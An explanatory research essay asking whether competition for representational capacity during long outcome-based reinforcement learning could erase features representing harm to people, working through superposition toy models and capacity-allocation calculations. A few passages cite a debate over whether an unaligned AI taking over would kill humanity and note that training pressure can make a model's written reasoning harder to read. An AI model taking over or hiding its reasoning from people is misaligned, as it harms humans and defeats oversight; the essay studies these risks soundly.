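# Could competition for representational capacity erase value-laden features from a neural network?

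## What does it mean for features to compete for capacity?

A neural network turns each input into a fixed-length list of numbers at each layer and computes its output from these lists. A layer can represent many more distinct pieces of information, or features, than it has numbers, but this causes some confusion between them. Capacity competition is the idea that features share a limited amount of room, so when training gives more room to some, less remains for others.

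Developers first train large language models on an enormous body of human writing, from which the models presumably learn to represent things people care about, such as whether a plan would hurt someone. Developers then train them further on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where the reward depends on getting the right answer. If this later training needs a lot of capacity and rarely needs the representation of harm to people, could it displace that representation entirely?

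### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input or context that a network represents, such as that a text is in French or that the speaker is angry. The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the list of numbers the layer computes). When the feature is present, the layer adds an arrow in that direction, and when several features are present their arrows add up. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, call this arrow the *feature vector*. If its length is zero, the layer does not represent the feature. Later layers recover a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along a matching direction. Much of this vocabulary goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who warn that treating features as directions "isn't a trivial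 claim" and do not settle on one definition of a feature.

If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, the arrows representing those features can all be at right angles, and no feature disturbs the reading of another. If there are more features than dimensions, some arrows have to overlap. This arrangement is called *superposition*, and it causes *interference*, an error in which one active feature partly reads as another.

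Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features, each a single number, into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five. Each feature's representation can be drawn as an arrow from a common centre on a sheet of paper. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When all five were equally important and each was active on only 5 percent of inputs, the arrows pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

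The pentagon works because the network can remove most of the interference between features when they are rarely active together. If the arrows have length one and a single feature is active at full strength, its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, read 0.31 although they are absent, and the two features on the far side read −0.81. The toy network sets negative readings to zero and subtracts a small constant from the rest, which removes most of the false signal. When two features are active together, however, their arrows can add up to something that resembles a third. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, an active feature is the only one active about four times in five.

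A feature's value to the network depends on two quantities. Its *frequency*, $p$, is the share of inputs on which it is active; a "sparser" feature has a lower $p$. Its *importance* is the weight that the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) puts on representing the feature accurately when it is active. Leaving a feature out raises the average loss by an amount proportional to frequency times importance. A feature is low-value when this product is small.

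How much room does each feature get? Masip and colleagues measure it with the *allocated capacity* of feature $i$, which is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues call dimensionality:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the feature vector, the sum runs over all features including $i$ itself, and $C_i$ is zero if the vector has length zero. $C_i$ is the fraction of one dimension that the feature has to itself. An arrow at right angles to all others has $C = 1$. Each of the pentagon's five arrows has $C = 2/5$, so their capacities add up to two, the number of dimensions on the sheet.

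Now make one of the five features rarer. The other arrows move in on it, and past a certain point the arrangement flips: the rare feature's arrow has length zero, and the remaining four form two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions along its own line. Each of the four now has $C = 1/2$, and the total is still two. The two fifths of a dimension that the rare feature had held went to the other four. That is capacity competition in its simplest form. (The capacities add up to the number of dimensions only when the features pack efficiently, which Elhage and colleagues observed in their toy networks and did not prove in general.)

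During further training, a feature can lose capacity because its arrow turns towards another one or because it shrinks, which Masip and colleagues call *fading*. Shrinking reduces capacity only when arrows overlap. A short arrow with a dimension to itself still has $C = 1$, but one that overlaps with longer arrows is obscured by their noise. They also describe *readout misalignment*, where the layer still encodes the feature but later computation reads along the wrong direction. If the feature has kept its full capacity, adjusting the readout fixes this. *Feature loss* is worse because the feature can no longer be recovered from the activations. In suppression, by contrast, the feature is still there but has no effect on behaviour.

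### Two kinds of training, and two instruments

*Pretraining* is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Almost any property of the text can help with some prediction, so the model benefits from learning a wide range of features. For example, it can better predict how a story about a cruel landlord continues if it represents who is suffering and who is to blame.

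In *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at a problem and a checker scores the results, for example by running a program against tests. The training algorithm then makes the patterns behind the better attempts more likely and those behind the worse ones less likely. The reward depends on the result of an attempt, not on how the model reached it. Reinforcement learning can also reward traits such as honesty and concern for human welfare, as in the training with realistic conversations that OpenAI describes on its alignment research blog. Features that carry such concern would be clearly useful under that kind of reward. The worry about capacity applies to training in which the reward does not take such traits into account.

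Researchers have to estimate a large model's features because they cannot read them directly from its activations. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations as the sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Because it can use only a few vectors at a time, they often correspond to recognisable things. A *crosscoder* does the same for several layers or models at once. When it compares two models, each dictionary entry has a separate vector for each model, so a long vector in one and a near-zero vector in the other suggests that only the first model represents that feature. Masip and colleagues use crosscoders to follow features through an image-recognition network as it learns a sequence of tasks. A crosscoder alone cannot establish that a feature has gone, because the feature can be missing from the dictionary and still be present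 in the model.

### Would any concern for people survive?

This matters because of an older dispute over whether a powerful AI system would retain some small concern for humans if its makers failed to align it (give it the goals they intended). Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an indifferent system would use up the resources that people need to live. He grants that a system that cared about people would spare them, but he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that holds up as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

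Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the post. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a very faint preference for sparing people could tip the decision. He argued that humanity as a whole would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year by his estimate, on all sorts of causes, including respecting gods that most people doubt exist. Preferences form messily, he said, and he saw no plausible AI psychology that would justify confidence in complete indifference. He could imagine putting the chance of a little concern as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent. He still thought that a takeover had about an even chance of killing billions, mostly through conflict.

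Soares replied that an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an optimised imitation of people rather than leave actual people alone. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether any concern survives and partly about what that concern is for. Competition for capacity bears mainly on whether any survives, since a feature that persists could still direct concern at the wrong thing.

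Christiano's side can point to a concrete source for that faint preference in language models, whose training text is full of people who care about one another. Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, grants for the sake of argument that pretraining produces a system that can imitate many kinds of writer, and that later training selects one decent, human-like character from among them. Bostock even thinks this approach works now, but predicts that a huge amount of further reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would not let that character's values develop as a person's would, because people do not grow up that way. One commenter disagreed, expecting that the motives training had strengthened along the way would mostly persist.

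Bostock pictures the model as a market of traders, each betting on how a text continues. Training moves money from the traders behind bad attempts to those behind good ones. This differs from competition for capacity because the money stands for influence over the output, and a trader that loses its money may still be represented in the activations. Similarly, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* says that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, makes a rude character less likely to appear without necessarily erasing it. The post also gives a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning only changes which character appears, since under enough pressure a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read, but this doesn't show whether the training uses up capacity.

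### The hypothesis as five premises

Here, a feature is *value-laden* if its activity inclines the model towards or against an action on evaluative grounds. For example, a feature that represents harm to someone might do this. The claim that long reinforcement learning would erase such features requires all of the following to be true.

1. Capacity is limited, and the features that a model already represents take up enough of it that new ones must displace old ones.
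2. When room is short, training drops the features of low value, those that are rarely active or matter little to the loss.
3. Value-laden features have low value under outcome-based reinforcement learning.
4. That training demands a lot of new capacity.
5. Features that the network has already learned are really removed, instead of lingering unused.

The premises about limited capacity and new demand have to be weighed together, because a model with plenty of spare room could absorb heavy new demand without displacing anything, while a nearly full one might lose features to a modest demand. The meaning of "importance" in the third premise also differs somewhat between toy networks and reinforcement learning. In a toy network, the experimenter sets it as a number. In reinforcement learning, it depends on how much the reward would fall if the model ignored the feature, which nobody sets directly.

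Elhage and colleagues fitted each two-dimensional network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. The vanished arrow therefore shows which arrangement is best for a given set of frequencies. It leaves open the fifth premise, that a network which had already learned all five features would give one up when that feature became less frequent.

No publication appears to make this whole argument, so it has to be assembled from parts. Elhage and colleagues describe how features compete for capacity, and Masip and colleagues extend this to networks that continue learning, but neither group writes about values. Brazilek and Seawell (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, study how standard later training degrades compassion that earlier training had instilled in a language model. This is the kind of loss at issue here, but it could have several causes other than limited capacity.

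*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work, and it studies superposition inside a reinforcement-learning loop. Its simplest agent chooses between two routes, S and E. On either route, the agent meets two of three features and has to report their values using a code with only two dimensions. Features 1 and 2 never occur together on S, so the best code for an agent that always takes S places both on the same line, which does no harm there. On E, the two features occur together half the time, and the agent confuses them. In one worked example, this code earns 0 on S and −0.5 on E, while a code fitted to E would earn 0.5 there with the same two dimensions. The agent learns to avoid E, the better route, because taking S never gave it a reason to represent features 1 and 2 separately.

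Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks that learned from reward alone. Only 4 of the 100 runs that started with a low probability of choosing E ended up preferring it, compared with all 100 runs that started with a high probability. When the networks had room for 64 dimensions instead of two, every run came to prefer E.

This supports one part of the hypothesis, that reinforcement learning can allocate scarce capacity according to the situations the agent's own behaviour produces, with errors in rare situations carrying too little weight to correct the allocation. The 64-dimension result is evidence against the hypothesis for any model with spare capacity. The damage in these agents also differs from the erasure the hypothesis requires, because two features come to share a line and neither has to shrink to length zero. Moreover, the agents are tiny, and none of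 their features represents a value.

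## How does a small network choose which features to represent?

Training selects features by trading off two kinds of error. A network that leaves a feature out gets it wrong whenever it is active, but adding an arrow for that feature may disturb the readings of others. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, both errors are simple enough to write down, so we can work out when a feature is worth representing.

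### The toy network

Every input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Feature $i$ is zero with probability $S_i$ and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its frequency is $p_i = 1 - S_i$. In most runs the features are independent and equally frequent. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

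Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the feature vector $W_i$, so $Wx$ adds up the feature vectors, each scaled by its feature's value, and multiplying by $W^T$ gives a reading along each one. The network then adds a learned bias $b_i$ to each reading, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative results into zero. If the network leaves out a feature, the bias settles at that feature's average value, which is the best available guess. The small constant that the pentagon network subtracted from its readings is a slightly negative bias.

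Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Elhage and colleagues compare this network with a linear one that lacks the ReLU. The linear network keeps the $m$ most important features at right angles to one another and drops the rest, however sparse they are. Adapting an earlier analysis of linear networks, they write its loss roughly as

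$$L \sim \sum_i I_i (1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their arrows overlap. In a linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile.

The ReLU changes this. Suppose the arrows for two features point in opposite directions and only the first feature is active. The reading for the second feature is then negative. A linear network would output that negative number, but the ReLU turns it into zero, which is correct because the second feature is inactive.

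Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on a larger set of 20 features, with 5 dimensions to represent them. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. When every feature was always active, the ReLU network behaved like the linear one and represented only the five most important features. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them by arranging them in opposite pairs. Less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones kept their own until the features became sparser still. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

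A feature can therefore end up with no arrow, with an arrow that overlaps others, or with a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues looked for the boundaries between these outcomes by reducing the problem to two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from one tenth to ten times the first's, and the frequency of both features from 100 percent to 1 percent. They trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the worst. The outcome for the second feature changed abruptly across these settings.

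A calculation gave the same sharp boundaries. It compared three natural solutions: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and storing the two in opposite directions. Each has its own loss curve, and where two curves cross, the best solution switches. The best length for the second arrow then jumps between zero and one instead of growing gradually. A small change in the data can therefore determine whether the best solution gives a feature a full-length arrow or none.

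### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues give the exact losses for these solutions in a code notebook. The derivation below is separate from theirs and uses only the definitions above.

Let the first feature have importance 1 and frequency $p_1$, and let the second have importance $I$, at most 1, and frequency $p_2$. If the network drops the second feature, the best it can do is output that feature's average value, $p_2/2$. The remaining error is the feature's variance. An active feature has an average square of $1/3$, so dropping it costs

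$$I\left(\frac{p_2}{3} - \frac{p_2^2}{4}\right)$$

Now suppose the network stores the two features in opposite directions, with arrows of length one and no bias. If only one is active, the network reproduces both perfectly. If both are active, the arrows partly cancel. The output for the stronger feature is the difference between the two values, and the output for the weaker one is zero. Both outputs are then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is $1/6$. Independent features are active together with probability $p_1 p_2$, so sharing costs

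$$\frac{p_1 p_2 (1 + I)}{6}$$

Sharing is cheaper than dropping the second feature when

$$I > \frac{p_1}{2 - 1.5\,p_2 - p_1}$$

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a general formula for how much adding an opposite arrow helps and hurts when all features are equally important. When feature values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives the same two amounts at $I = 1$.

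| Frequency of feature 1 | Frequency of feature 2 | Importance feature 2 needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Making the second feature a hundred times rarer barely changes the threshold, and the small change favours representing the feature. Rarity reduces both the benefit of representing the feature and the interference from doing so, and their shared factor $p_2$ cancels. Whether the network represents the second feature therefore depends mainly on how important it is when active, and on how often the other feature is active and interferes with it.

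The calculation slightly overstates the threshold for the second feature, because a trained network can also adjust the biases and the lengths of the arrows. When the first feature is active 10 percent of the time and the second is very rare, shortening the second arrow to about 0.6 lowers the threshold from 0.053 to about 0.046. The threshold still barely depends on how rare the feature is, since the harm and benefit of the shorter arrow also shrink together as the feature gets rarer.

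This is a problem for the premise that training drops rare features when capacity is limited. In this small case, if the competitor is active no more than about 10 percent of the time, a feature a tenth as important would still be represented even if it were active in only one in a million inputs, which would make the product of its frequency and importance tiny.

### Why a rare feature can still lose its place

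The collapse of the pentagon seems to contradict this result, in which rarity hardly mattered for two features on a line. Elhage and colleagues found that the best solution for five equally important features dropped one of them once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, so rarity decided the outcome.

One possible explanation is that the common features cause false readings in the rare feature's output. Those readings would add to the network's loss whenever a common feature is active, even if the rare one almost never is.

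The loss for inputs with a single active feature can test this. Elhage and colleagues write that loss out for features of equal frequency. If the frequencies differ, each term also carries the frequency of whichever feature is active. When all features are fairly rare, the cost of false readings in output $j$ is then approximately

$$I_j \sum_{i \neq j} p_i \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i\, x + b_j)^2\, dx$$

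The explanation is right about this penalty, which does not depend on the frequency $p_j$ of the feature being read and so stays the same when only feature $j$ becomes rarer.

Two opposite arrows cause no false readings, because $W_j \cdot W_i$ is negative and the ReLU removes negative values. That is why rarity made so little difference on the line. But a network can avoid false readings this way only if every two arrows are at least a right angle apart, and at most $2m$ such arrows fit in $m$ dimensions. Two dimensions have room for four, in two opposite pairs. A fifth would be less than a right angle from at least one of them.

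Suppose the four common features, each with frequency $p$, stay in their two pairs, and a fifth feature with frequency $p_5$ enters with a short arrow of length $a$. All five are equally important. To a first approximation, representing the fifth feature reduces its own error by $2p_5a^2/3$. When it is active, it causes false readings in the others that cost $p_5a^2/3$. When the others are active, they cause false readings in its output that cost $pa^2/3$. The net gain is

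$$\frac{a^2}{3}(p_5 - p)$$

which is negative as soon as the fifth feature is rarer than the others. A short arrow does not pay for itself, because the common features disturb it too often.

The pentagon avoids this problem by moving all five arrows, but each arrow then has two neighbours close enough to cause false readings in its output, which makes ten sources of false readings in all. Two affect the fifth feature's output and two come from the fifth feature. The other six are among the four common features, which could sit in opposite pairs without causing false readings if the fifth were gone. When the fifth feature becomes rarer, only the two sources that come from it produce false readings less often.

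With arrows of length one and no bias, lowering the fifth feature's frequency from 5 to 2 percent cuts the benefit of representing it by 59 percent, from 0.0160 to 0.0066. The loss from false readings falls by only 12 percent, from 0.0159 to 0.0140. A trained network makes this loss considerably smaller by using negative biases and moving the arrows, but the figures still show why there is pressure against representing a rare feature. Some of the pressure comes from leakage into the rare feature's own output, and more comes from crowding the other four features.

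The short-arrow calculation also fits Elhage and colleagues' report that training had trouble moving between arrangements. They had to plot the inferior solutions as well to see that the pentagon's loss curve crosses that of the two pairs. When the fifth feature is only a little rarer than the others, the pentagon is still the best arrangement, but a network that has settled into two pairs gains nothing by giving the fifth feature a short arrow. It would have to rearrange all its arrows at once to reach the pentagon.

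Rarity therefore puts a value-laden feature at risk of being erased in a crowded layer, where features cannot all avoid interfering with one another. When there are few features per dimension, whether a feature is represented depends mostly on its importance.

### Sparser overall, or rarer than the rest

A small network can represent more features when they all become sparser together, but if only one feature becomes rarer, it loses capacity to the others.

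Both effects follow from the errors described above. If every feature becomes ten times rarer, the benefit of representing each one falls tenfold, and so does the error from false readings when a single feature is active. But any two features are active together a hundred times less often, so the errors that occur when they are fall much faster than the benefits. If only one feature becomes rarer, its benefit falls, but other features cause false readings in its output as often as before.

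Guo and colleagues find both effects at a much larger scale, in toy networks with 10,000 equally important features. If the network is too narrow, it represents some features and leaves the rest with arrows of almost zero length, even when all of them are equally frequent. As the network becomes wider, more features get arrows until all are represented. The width at which this happens grows in proportion to

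$$\bar{E} \log \frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of features active at once. For 10,000 features, reducing $\bar{E}$ from 50 to 10 lowers this quantity from about 265 to about 69. (The actual width also depends on a constant factor.) Sparser data therefore need a much narrower network.

When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others while holding $\bar{E}$ fixed, the network needed more width to represent them all. In the narrow networks, frequent features were more likely to get arrows, and the rarest features were the last to get them. Frequent features also took up more of the available dimensions and had less interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, similarly expect more superposition when features are sparser and when their frequencies are more equal.

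Long training on programming and mathematics would presumably make features that represent harm to people rarer relative to task features. It would not make all features sparser together. The second effect is therefore the relevant one, and the fact that sparse features pack well is not very reassuring by itself.

The rule that networks drop rare features first has exceptions, however. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) ran small, informal experiments on networks that had two dimensions to represent five features of unequal frequency. None of the networks represented all five, which fits the collapse of the pentagon. But when all the features were equally important, the networks dropped some of the most frequent ones. Jain had expected the opposite and had no clear explanation.

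A commenter suggested that very frequent features take up too much room, so the network does better by representing several sparser ones instead. A calculation for pairs of features that share a dimension supports this. In this example, a network has two dimensions and five equally important features, one active on 90 percent of inputs and four each active on 30 percent. If the network gives the frequent feature its own dimension, it can fit two of the others in the second dimension and must drop the remaining two, for a total loss of 0.185. If it drops the frequent feature and stores the other four in two pairs, the loss is 0.158. Dropping the frequent feature also adds less loss than one might expect, because a constant is a good guess for a feature that is almost always active.

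Guo and colleagues probably saw the usual order because they kept each feature active on a small share of inputs and varied the frequencies only moderately. Jain's result does not imply that a network would keep a feature that is already rare. It does mean that a task feature that is active almost all the time would not necessarily get its own dimension.

### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent. In real text, many features occur together, such as someone being hurt and someone being upset. Elhage and colleagues imitated this by pairing features so that both were active or neither was, although their values still varied separately.

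If the network has enough room, it places the arrows for the two features in a pair at right angles. With less room, it places them side by side. With even less, it merges them into one arrow for their principal component, the combination that captures most of their joint variation. For features $a$ and $b$, this is $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, and the network does not represent their difference, $(a - b)/\sqrt{2}$.

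In one experiment, a network had two dimensions to represent three pairs of features, and the two features in each pair were always active together. When the features were active on less than about 5 percent of inputs, the network represented all six separately, arranged in a hexagon. It merged one pair between about 5 and 15 percent, two pairs between about 15 and 20 percent, and all three from about 25 percent. Merging loses little information because the sum of a pair carries seven eighths of the features' average squared values, and the difference carries only one eighth (calculated from the definitions).

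A value-laden feature could therefore merge with another feature rather than disappear. A network that had merged "this would hurt someone" with "someone here is upset" would still react to most cases of harm, but it could not tell harm from distress. It would be bad at recognizing harm to a victim who is not upset because they do not yet know what is about to happen. Someone looking only for arrows of length zero might miss this loss.

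The toy networks tend to put features that are never active together in opposite directions on one line, where they can share a dimension without interfering with each other. The reinforcement-learning agents of Shi and colleagues saved room in a related way.

More realistic correlations can even help a rare feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Interference between related words often improved the reconstruction. For example, "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" because the two words tend to appear in the same passages. They explain that Elhage's pairs merged instead because no small set of shared directions captured most of the variation in that data.

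The clearest case is the word "Beatles", which was too infrequent to get a nearly independent dimension. When it was the only word in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. The network did much better with real passages, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test passages that contained the word. A negative bias kept the network from outputting "Beatles" for similar passages where the word was absent.

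This lets a rare feature survive in a crowded layer, but makes it depend on the features that usually appear with it. If a model represented harm to people in this way, it might recognise harm in a story full of cruelty and grief but miss it in a spreadsheet or a set of server commands. Prieto and colleagues did not test such a case, and single words are much simpler than a judgement about harm. They also found that related features cluster more when the network is very narrow or when training penalises large weights, as language model training commonly does.

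### What may not carry over to real networks

Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that the neat geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model. In the experiments described here, the network only has to store and reproduce its inputs.

A language model has to predict text or solve a task, and its features matter only because of how later layers use them. One feature may serve many purposes, so it can be much more important than one would guess from its most obvious use. Its importance can also be close to zero if the training task never depends on it. The toy results don't provide a way to measure a feature's frequency or importance in a large model.

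Guo and colleagues likewise leave open whether their results hold for other architectures and loss functions. Their calculations also treat interference as random noise and features as mostly independent, and the experiments with words show that this is a considerable simplification. The general trade-off between a feature's benefit and the interference it causes probably applies more widely than any particular threshold, such as the factor of 2.5 at which the pentagon collapses.

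## How many competing features does it take to push one out?

Long training on programming and mathematics could add many features to a layer, and each might matter more to the training loss than a feature that represents harm to people. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treat capacity as a budget that training divides among features. They calculate exactly how training divides it in one small network, so we can count how many competing features it takes to push out one of low importance.

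### Why the budget is fixed

A feature's allocated capacity, $C_i$, also measures how accurately the network can read the feature. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and we read feature $i$ along its own arrow, then $C_i$ is the squared correlation between that reading and the feature's true value. A feature in the pentagon, with $C = 0.4$, accounts for 40 percent of the variance in its own reading, and interference from the other features accounts for the rest. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, likewise interpret capacity as a signal-to-noise ratio.

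Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, $D$.

The proof is roughly as follows. Each of the $N$ features has a list of the overlaps between its arrow and all $N$ arrows. Each list is a vector in $N$-dimensional space, but because the arrows have only $D$ dimensions, all the lists lie in a subspace of at most $D$ dimensions. $C_i$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the $i$-th list and the $i$-th coordinate axis. Within the subspace, the vector closest in angle to that axis is the perpendicular projection of the axis's unit vector, so $C_i$ is at most the squared length of this projection. The squared lengths of all $N$ projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the $C_i$ add up to at most $D$.

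### The price of capacity

If more capacity for a feature never makes the loss worse, the best network uses the whole budget. Finding the best division then means minimising

$$L(C_1, \dots, C_N) + \lambda \left( \sum_i C_i - D \right), \qquad 0 \le C_i \le 1$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of capacity. A feature's marginal benefit is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more capacity, $-\partial L / \partial C_i$. At the optimum, there are three possibilities:

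- The feature gets nothing if even its first sliver of capacity is worth no more than $\lambda$.
- It gets part of a dimension if its marginal benefit falls to exactly $\lambda$ somewhere between 0 and 1.
- It gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still at least $\lambda$ when $C_i = 1$.

If two features with partial shares had different marginal benefits, moving a little capacity to the one with the higher benefit would reduce the loss. Their marginal benefits therefore have to be equal. The shared value is the one at which the capacity used by all the features adds up to $D$, and it rises when more useful features compete for capacity.

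This argument works for any definition of capacity under which extra capacity never hurts and every division of the budget is achievable with some arrangement of arrows.

Features share dimensions when returns are diminishing, meaning that each additional unit of capacity helps less than the one before. When returns are increasing, giving one feature a whole dimension and another none is better than giving each half, so every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

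### A network that can be solved exactly

The networks of Elhage and colleagues store a list of features and reproduce it. Scherlis and colleagues instead give their network a small computation to do. It has to output a single number, the weighted sum of the squares of all the features:

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$$

The network has $D$ neurons. Each adds up the features with its own weights and squares the result, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. The network could compute $y$ perfectly if it had one neuron per feature. With fewer neurons, some have to mix features, and squaring a mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$ also produces the product $x_1 x_2$. Interference here means these products, which are not part of the target.

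The importance of a feature is its coefficient $v_i$. A feature with $v = 0.1$ contributes a tenth as much to the target as one with $v = 1$, and leaving it out adds a hundredth as much to the loss, because the loss squares the error. Importance is slightly different in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, where it multiplies a feature's squared error directly.

The *kurtosis* $k$ measures a feature's sparsity. It is the average of $x_i^4$ when the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is large for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally far from zero. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and its values are spread evenly when it is active, $k = 1.8/p$, so a feature with $k = 30$ is active 6 percent of the time and one with $k = 300$ is active 0.6 percent of the time. Because the variance is fixed at 1, a rarer feature takes larger values when it is active.

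For independent features, the average loss is

$$L = (k-1) \sum_i (n_i - v_i)^2 + 2 \sum_i n_i^2 \left( \frac{1}{C_i} - 1 \right)$$

where $n_i$ is the squared length of the feature's arrow and also the coefficient that the network actually gives to $x_i^2$. The first sum penalises responses that are too weak or too strong, and the second penalises spurious products. Each term depends on a single feature's length and capacity, so all the interference between features is contained in the $C_i$. When $k$ is large, the first sum matters much more than the second, and the network can tolerate a lot of overlap.

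For $k$ above 3, the best allocation is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3} \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. In this formula, $\lambda$ stands for the ratio $n_i / C_i$, which is the same for all features that share dimensions. The price in the earlier sense is $2\lambda^2$, so the two rise and fall together. When $k$ is below 3, which for evenly spread values means that features are active more than 60 percent of the time, the $D$ most important features get a dimension each and the others get nothing.

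### Crowding out one feature

This example uses a layer with 10 dimensions, one value-laden feature with $v = 0.1$, and a growing number of task features with $v = 1$ that help to earn reward. The figures below come from putting these values into the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues, who do not work through this case themselves. The response, $n/v$, is the network's reaction to the value-laden feature as a share of the correct reaction.

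| Competitors | Capacity, $k = 30$ | Response, $k = 30$ | Capacity, $k = 300$ | Response, $k = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.033 | 33% | 0.093 | 94% |
| 12 | 0.017 | 20% | 0.077 | 93% |
| 14 | 0.005 | 6% | 0.065 | 91% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% | 0.060 | 91% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 0.014 | 68% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.004 | 37% |
| 165 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The entry for 12 competitors at $k = 30$ follows from requiring the 13 capacities to add up to 10, which gives $\lambda = 29 \times 12.1 / 296 \approx 1.185$. The value-laden feature's capacity is then $(29/27) \times (0.1/1.185) - 2/27 \approx 0.017$, and each competitor gets about 0.83.

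At $k = 30$, the tenth competitor alone takes 97 percent of the value-laden feature's capacity. With nine competitors, every feature can have its own dimension. The threshold, meaning the marginal benefit a feature needs to hold on to capacity, is then at most 0.02, which is the value-laden feature's marginal benefit when it has nearly a whole dimension. A task feature's marginal benefit at that point is still 2, so the tenth competitor raises the threshold to just over 2. The value-laden feature's marginal benefit is that high only while it has less than about 0.03 of a dimension, so it keeps only about that much. The threshold then rises more slowly, to 2.8 with 12 competitors and 4.2 with 15. With 15, the value-laden feature gets nothing, because its marginal benefit is only 4.2 even for the first sliver of capacity.

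At $k = 300$, the feature also loses most of its capacity to the tenth competitor, but its response hardly changes. Spurious products arise only when two features are active together, which is now so rare that a feature can work well with less than a tenth of a dimension. A feature can therefore lose much of its capacity without losing much function.

In general, once the dimensions have run out, the feature disappears when the number of competitors reaches

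$$\frac{v\,(k-3)\,D}{2\,(1-v)}$$

Since $k$ is $1.8/p$, the number of competitors *active at once* is nearly the same in both cases. Fifteen competitors at 6 percent average 0.9 active, and 165 at 0.6 percent average 0.99. For sparse features, the limit is about $0.9\,D\,v/(1-v)$ active competitors, which is a tenth of the number of dimensions when $v = 0.1$ and just under a hundredth when $v = 0.01$. The limit grows in proportion to the layer's width, which resembles the relationship between width and active features that Guo and colleagues found in ReLU networks.

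With the number of competitors fixed at 12, the value-laden feature's capacity depends on its importance, $v$. At $k = 30$, it gets a whole dimension if $v$ is above about 1.3. At $v = 1$, it is as important as a task feature and gets 0.77 of a dimension. Its capacity falls to 0.36 at $v = 0.5$, 0.11 at $v = 0.2$ and 0.017 at $v = 0.1$, and it gets nothing if $v$ is below about 0.082. Making all the features ten times sparser ($k = 300$) lowers this cutoff to about 0.008, so a feature can survive with about a tenth of the importance.

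In this network, any response to a feature with $v = 0$ would be an error, so the feature's best arrow has length zero at any level of sparsity, even if there are spare dimensions. Training would then remove the feature by discouraging the response, without any competition for capacity.

### What the example assumes

The example gives all features the same kurtosis, so they all become sparser together. A value-laden feature might instead become rarer than the task features around it. The derivation of the loss still works if each feature has its own $k$, so we can calculate this case too.

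Suppose the value-laden feature is active on 0.6 percent of inputs and its competitors on 6 percent, and that when active it is no stronger than before. Its variance is then a tenth as large. Rescaling the variance to 1 gives $v = 0.01$ and $k = 300$. With 12 competitors, its capacity is 0.002 instead of 0.017, but its response is still about a fifth of the correct one. It now disappears with the sixteenth competitor rather than the fifteenth.

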